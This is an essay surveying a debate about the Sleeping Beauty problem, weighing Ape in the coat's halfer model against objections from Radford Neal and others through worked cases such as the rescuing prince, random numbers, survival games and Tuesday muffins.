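Whether H2 belongs on the list depends on what "you" means. A reader of the follow-up asked why a thirder couldn't use "you" to refer to a person who might have existed. Ape in the coat answered that thirders could in principle, but they would then be claiming that a process picks souls at random from a stock and gives them bodies, and would need some evidence for that.

The same demand applies to the program. It chooses your room at random after Tails, but the incubator as described makes no such choice and simply creates one person in each room. *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* is about this distinction. If someone gasses a hundred people in a hallway and puts each in a random room, your chance of waking in Room 1 is plainly 1%. If a machine goes from room to room creating one person in each, nothing random happens, and you are uncertain only about which of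 those people you are. The post's author thinks that anyone who treats the second question like the first should justify doing so. Ape in the coat replied that the hundred rooms are still a hundred separate outcomes, since each person is created in only one of them, whereas the Beauty who wakes on Tuesday has already lived through Monday.

The reader of the follow-up pressed the point with a new jacket case. After Heads, the machine creates one person in a blue jacket and, some time later, another without one, so nobody draws lots for the jacket. Ape in the coat said the answer was still 1/3 and that this still counted as random sampling, provided you weren't guaranteed to be the first person. The reader asked whether this treated you as a random sample without any sampling. Ape in the coat answered that what "you" refers to depends on the experiment, that a coin toss counts as a random sample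 even if it happened a year ago, and that the idea of random sampling needed a fuller explanation in a later post. The comparison with the coin doesn't help, because nobody did anything like tossing a coin to decide which of the two people you would be.

Bostrom has a better defence of the random room. He argues that the prisoners in his dungeon should be 90% confident of a blue cell even if they have been there since birth and no random process ever assigned them, because their ignorance is enough. Ape in the coat could say the same about the two rooms, but would then have to stop asking thirders for a mechanism that selects souls. The cases would still differ in that you can wonder which room you are in but can't seriously wonder whether you exist. That may be a good reason to leave H2 out, but it is a philosophical premise, and a thirder can deny it without misdescribing the machine.

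Ape in the coat's fullest answer came in November 2023, in *Antropical Probabilities Are Fully Explained by Difference in Possible Outcomes*. It adds a Visitor, who enters one of the two rooms at random and may find it empty. H2 is possible for the Visitor, so the Visitor's credence in Heads should be 1/3 on meeting somebody and 1/2 on learning that this is Room 1. The person in the room can't find her own room empty, so her credence should be 1/2 before she learns which room she is in and 2/3 on learning that it is Room 1. Ape in the coat holds that both are right, and that each will make the most money by betting at their own odds.

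In 400 runs, the Visitor meets somebody about 300 times, 100 of them after Heads. Ape in the coat gets 1/2 for the occupant by following one particular person who exists in every run and meets the Visitor in 100 Heads runs and 100 Tails runs. But if the occupant bets on Heads at every one of the 300 meetings, occupants win 100 bets and lose 200, just as the Visitors would. The person who exists in every run is an addition to the story. *Which Questions Are Anthropic Questions?* remarks that when such experiments are repeated, it seems absurd to say that you are one of the people created each time.

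The same choice divides two readers of the original post over a case of repeated splitting. Each night somebody tosses a coin and, only if it lands Tails, splits you into two people with all your memories. One reader argued that as you repeat the experiment, you will count about as many Heads as Tails. A later reader replied that a copy picked at random after a month would report about twice as many Tails as Heads. In that reader's short simulation, the total share of Tails was usually between 0.6 and 0.7. You get the first answer if you follow one line of descent, choosing a copy at random at each split. You get the second if you pick from everyone alive at the end, because lines with more Tails have left more copies.

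The second charge is partly right about Elga's proof. The proof's Monday step gets much of its force from the fact that the researchers could toss the coin on Monday night, so a thirder can't apply it unchanged to a machine that creates both people at once. To answer 1/3 there too, that thirder needs SIA or an argument that the timing is irrelevant. But a thirder who already holds SIA has the same reason for answering 1/3 in both setups and never needed Elga's proof for either. The charge of inconsistency applies only to thirders who rest both answers on the proof alone, and Ape in the coat doesn't name any.

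## Whether a single awakening can have a probability

Elga's proof divides Beauty's credence among H1, T1 and T2, which from here on again stand for a coin result and a day. *Anthropical Motte and Bailey in two versions of Sleeping Beauty* objects to this division. Probability theory divides a total of 1 among mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the six faces of a die. But after Tails, T1 and T2 both happen to the same person, one after the other. Ape in the coat concludes that nobody can "lawfully use probability theory" on the three as if they were alternatives. If so, Beauty has no credence that today is Monday, and Lewis's figures are as baseless as Elga's. Radford Neal disputed this in the longest exchange in the comments.

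### Beauty walks out

Neal asked his readers to suppose that the researchers toss the coin on Sunday and leave it on a table in the room next to Beauty's. She wakes up meaning to go along with the experiment, but then decides that she has better things to do. She looks at the coin, goes outside and finds out what day it is. She will discover that she is in exactly one of H1, T1 and T2, so her probabilities for the three should already add up to 1 before she gets out of bed. Neal held that this assumes only that it either is or isn't Monday, whether or not she knows which.

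Ape in the coat replied that a Beauty who walks out has broken the experiment, and that if she would leave on Tuesday, she would already have left on Monday. Neal had chosen the example of the aunt to avoid the second objection, because Beauty is unlikely to have had such a stray memory at another waking. He added that people constantly judge what they would find if they did something they don't intend to do.

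Neal is right that the situations Beauty might be in when she wakes are mutually exclusive. After Tails, a Monday waking and a Tuesday waking both take place in the same run of the experiment. But Beauty wonders what day it is now, and "it is now Monday" and "it is now Tuesday" are never true together. This exclusivity doesn't establish that each of the three situations has probability 1/3, since Lewis's 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 also add up to 1.

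### The interrupted Beauty

Ape in the coat then argued that walking out changes the probabilities. Suppose that at each waking there is a small chance e that a prince bursts in and rescues Beauty, which ends the experiment. After Heads, the chance of a rescue is e. After Tails the prince has two opportunities, so the chance is 1 − (1 − e)², or 2e − e². Therefore

P(Tails | rescued) = (2e − e²) ÷ (e + 2e − e²) = (2 − e) ÷ (3 − e).

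If e is 1%, this is 0.666, and it approaches 2/3 as rescues become rarer. A rescued Beauty who says "Tails" is right in about two-thirds of the runs that end in a rescue, with each run counted once. Ape in the coat holds that the three situations become proper alternatives when Beauty is rescued, and that a Beauty who is not rescued should stay at 1/2.

A thirder agrees about the rescued Beauty, but holds that the prince's appearance is no evidence about the coin, since he is equally likely to appear at any waking. On this view, Beauty's credence in Tails is (2 − e) ÷ (3 − e) both before and after he appears.

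Neal illustrated the difference with an example. Beauty wakes and judges the probability of heads to be 1/2. An eagle then drops a dead rat outside her window, which reminds her that life is short, so she decides to leave. She reconsiders the coin and now judges the probability to be 1/3. Neal called this absurd. Ape in the coat accepted it, provided that the rat really was a chance event, and offered other examples, such as a sleeping pill that causes a panic attack on one day in a thousand.

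The evidence for staying at 1/2 was another program, and Neal objected that it recorded only one guess for an undisturbed run, even after Tails. Ape in the coat answered that it recorded one guess for an interrupted run too. But one guess is enough for an interrupted run, because a rescued Beauty has only one waking at which to report a rescue. An undisturbed Beauty wakes twice after Tails, so the answer depends on whether the program records one guess or two.

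Another commenter tried the program with frequent interruptions and expected a lack of interruption to favour Heads. Ape in the coat agreed that it should, once the program stopped counting a quiet Monday that came before an interrupted Tuesday. The probability of Heads in a run with no interruptions is 1 ÷ (2 − e), which rises from 1/2 towards 1 as e grows. Beauty can't use this figure because she learns only that nobody has interrupted her at this waking, not that the whole run was quiet.

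### Unlikely details

Neal then pointed out that something unlikely happens at every waking. A fly crawls across the wall in a particular direction, a cloud dims the light, or Beauty happens to think about aardvarks. The same details are unlikely to recur on the other day, so two wakings are about twice as likely as one to include them. By Ape in the coat's own reasoning about the prince, Beauty's credence in Heads should therefore always be 1/3.

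Ape in the coat answered that Beauty must single out the detail beforehand. If she names a number and a random number generator then produces it, she has evidence for Tails. If she sees the number 71 without having named it, she has learned only that the generator produced some number, which was certain to happen. Neal replied that a Bayesian uses all the data. A researcher with results from 1,000 patients can't use only the first 700 to calculate the odds that a treatment works, and Beauty likewise can't replace "71" with "some number".

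Suppose the generator picks a number from 0 to 99 at each waking, and the experiment is run 20,000 times, with Heads in half the runs. Beauty will see 71 in about 100 of the Heads runs and 199 of the Tails runs. If she says "Tails" only when she sees 71, she is right in 199 runs out of 299. The same is true of every other number. But adding up the 299 runs for each of the hundred numbers gives 29,900, more than the actual 20,000, because nearly every Tails run is counted under two different numbers. If she says "Tails" whatever she sees, she is right in only 10,000 of the 20,000 runs.

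So Ape in the coat is right that Beauty needs to choose a number in advance if she wants to pick out runs in which Tails is the better guess. But Neal has the better case about what she should believe. When she sees 71, she learns that this run includes a waking with that number, which is about twice as likely after Tails whether or not she named 71 beforehand. This is a fact about the whole run, so someone who accepts only such facts can't easily dismiss it. A halfer could reply that *this* waking had a 1 in 100 chance of showing 71 however the coin landed, but that gives a probability to a single waking, which Ape in the coat won't do.

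Neal's argument depends on the two wakings differing in some detail. If the researchers could make them identical, no detail would be more likely after Tails, and the argument would leave Heads at 1/2. Neal regards such perfect duplication as a fantasy, not part of the actual problem. Elga's answer doesn't depend on the wakings being different. Ape in the coat's *Lessons from Failed Attempts to Model Sleeping Beauty Problem* (February 2024) quotes a passage in which Elga allows that Beauty may know in advance exactly what she will experience on Monday.

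Another difference is that Ape in the coat starts with Sunday's credence of 1/2 and asks what has happened to change it, while Neal asks what Beauty's present evidence supports. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, a blog post about a paper he published in 2025, thinks the solution depends on this difference. If rationality requires people's beliefs to be constrained by their earlier ones, he considers 1/2 the most plausible answer. If it doesn't, he thinks the answer is 1/3. Schwarz is a halfer, but he also gives Beauty a credence of 3/4 that it is Monday, which conflicts with the claim that "today is Monday" has no probability.

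### Guess right once and you live

Neal's test of a probability is whether it leads to good decisions. One commenter devised a game in which Beauty guesses the coin at each waking and the researchers kill her at the end unless at least one guess was right. If she always says "Heads" or always says "Tails", she survives half the time. She can do better by guessing at random, since two different guesses after Tails are sure to save her. If she says "Heads" with probability h at each waking, her chance of survival is

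½h + ½(1 − h²).

This is highest when h is 1/2, and it is then 5/8.

Neal asked whether Beauty would keep to this plan when she woke. Suppose she considers only her present guess and assumes she will follow the plan at any other waking. A thirder gives herself a 2/3 chance of surviving if she says "Tails". If she says "Heads", she survives if the coin landed Heads, or if it landed Tails and her other guess is "Tails". Her chance is then 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3, so she has no reason to depart from the plan. A halfer gives herself a 1/2 chance if she says "Tails" and a 1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4 chance if she says "Heads". She therefore says "Heads", and if she reasons this way at every waking, she survives only half the time.

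The commenter had first taken the 50–50 plan as a sign that Beauty's credence was 1/2. Neal replied that because she is trying to stay alive, how often she should make a guess needn't match how likely that guess is to be right. The commenter then tried biased coins and agreed. If the coin lands Heads with probability k, she should say "Heads" at each waking with probability h = k ÷ (2 − 2k) when k is below 2/3, and always when k is 2/3 or more. Whatever the bias, a thirder who adjusts her credence for the extra waking finds no reason to abandon the best plan.

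But Neal's halfer fails partly because she treats her other guess as fixed while she changes this one. She could instead reason that she will have the same information at any other waking, and so will adopt the same policy. She would then be choosing h for the whole run. Her credence of 1/2 would give the formula above, and she would survive 5/8 of the time.

A thirder who reasons about whole plans after waking does worse. She maximises ⅓h + ⅔(1 − h²), so she says "Heads" a quarter of the time and survives in 19 out of 32 runs.

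| Credence in Heads | What she evaluates on waking | Chance of saying "Heads" | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | This guess | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| 1/2 | This guess | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | The whole plan | 1/2 | 5/8 |
| 1/3 | The whole plan | 1/4 | 19/32 |

The game therefore tests a credence and a decision method together. Evaluating the single guess resembles causal decision theory, which judges an act by what it causes. Evaluating the plan is closer to evidential decision theory, which also considers what the act indicates about other things, such as Beauty's other guess. Schwarz uses the same distinction when he asks how confident Beauty should be on Wednesday that the coin landed Heads.

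Neal's argument does refute one of Ape in the coat's remarks, that thirders must correct their probability when only one bet per experiment counts. Suppose that Beauty can bet a dollar on Heads at even odds and that Tuesday's decision replaces Monday's. A thirder calculates an expected gain of (1/3 × $1) + (1/3 × $0) − (1/3 × $1) = $0, which is correct. A halfer with Lewis's credences who considers only the present bet expects to gain 25 cents.

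### The March 2024 model

*The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* turns the exclusivity objection into a model with only two outcomes, each with probability 1/2: Heads with a Monday waking, and Tails with wakings on both days. "A Monday waking happens in this experiment" has probability 1, and "a Tuesday waking happens in this experiment" has probability 1/2. "This awakening is on Monday" has no probability, because nothing in the model corresponds to "this awakening". Beauty learns on waking only that she wakes at least once, so her credence in Heads stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 if she learns that it is Monday.

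Ape in the coat supports the model with a test that repeats the experiment many times and records the coin and the day at every waking. Drawing entries at random with Elga's three equal probabilities gives the right proportions but the wrong order, because in the real list every "Tails and Tuesday" comes straight after a "Tails and Monday". Ape in the coat infers that Elga described a different experiment, in which a machine picks one of the three situations at random.

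The order shows that neighbouring entries depend on each other, but someone who has lost her place in the list can't use it to decide what to think about the entry she has reached. A comparison from a reader whom the post had persuaded illustrates this. Suppose a friend drives you through the night and wakes you at rest stop A, and also at rest stop B if the traffic is light. You wake at a stop, too groggy to know whether he has woken you before. B always comes after A, but you can still wonder which stop you are at.

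Another reader disputed the charge that such questions violate the axioms of probability. The reader argued that the axioms aren't about days or experiments in particular but apply to any set of mutually exclusive alternatives, and that choosing a set to represent a person's beliefs is a matter for philosophy. That is correct, but Ape in the coat still has a fair point, because the axioms don't provide the thirder's equal weights either.

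The model also runs into trouble with a variant from the comments. The researchers toss two coins and wake Beauty on the first day unless both show Heads. Overnight they turn the second coin over, and on the second day they follow the same rule. If the first coin landed Heads she wakes once, and if it landed Tails she wakes twice. Ape in the coat agreed that her credence in Heads for the first coin should be 1/3 if she learns that it is the first day or that it is the second, but insisted on 1/2 if she doesn't know which. Beauty would then know that learning the day would lower her credence, whichever day it was. Conservation of expected evidence, the principle Ape in the coat uses against thirders, forbids this. The model avoids the contradiction only because it doesn't treat the two days as alternatives with probabilities that could be used to average her credences.

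This model overturns the 2023 verdict that the motte is "fine", because counting per awakening counts a single outcome, Tails, twice. A third of awakenings still follow Heads, and Beauty can still use that fraction to set her bets. But under the 2024 model, a thirder who means only this by "my credence is 1/3" is making a mathematical mistake, rather than just speaking a different language, as Ape in the coat held in 2023.

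Lennart Ackermans, writing in June 2026, gives a reason to think that a single waking can be evidence. In *Lessons from Failed Attempts*, Ape in the coat had argued that Beauty can't treat "Heads and Tuesday" as a possibility because she is never awake to experience it. Ackermans's dreaming Beauty can be in that situation and wonder about it. Let x be her credence, while dreaming, that the coin landed Heads and it is Monday. Her credence in Heads is 1/2, and part of it belongs to Tuesday, so x is less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out "Heads and Tuesday", and her credence in Heads becomes

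x ÷ (x + 1/2),

which is below 1/2. If the two days seem equally likely in the dream, x is 1/4 and the answer is 1/3.

Ackermans aims this argument at halfers like Lewis, who accept conditionalising on news about what day it is, and says it doesn't refute double halfers. Ape in the coat, a double halfer in the classic setup, can refuse to give x a value.

### Acting on the chance that it is Tuesday

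Neal's muffin example makes that refusal harder to maintain. The muffins cause a stomach ache on Tuesday, so Beauty will eat one if the chance that it is Tuesday is below 30%. If "today is Tuesday" has no probability, she can't apply her rule, but she still has to eat the muffin or leave it.

A commenter on *The Solution to Sleeping Beauty* raised a similar case. One ice-cream stand opens only on Monday, another in the opposite direction opens only on Tuesday, and Beauty has to decide which way to walk. Ape in the coat answered that the Monday awakening happens in the experiment with probability 1 and the Tuesday awakening with probability 1/2, and so put the odds at 2 to 1 for Monday. Thirders get the same odds, because they assign 2/3 to Monday and 1/3 to Tuesday, while Lewis's position gives 3 to 1.

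The same method works for the muffins if Beauty evaluates a plan. Suppose she gains 3 points from a muffin and loses 10 from a stomach ache, which matches her 30% threshold. If she eats at every waking, then in 100 runs she will gain about 450 points from 150 muffins and lose about 500 from 50 stomach aches. She should leave the muffins alone, as the thirder said. A halfer who gives Tuesday a probability of 1/4 and considers only the muffin in front of her expects to gain half a point, so she eats it.

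Beauty can therefore use Ape in the coat's model to choose correctly without assigning a probability to Tuesday. But she has to count two muffins after Tails and one after Heads, so she still counts each awakening when she values her plans, even though the model excludes that count from her beliefs.
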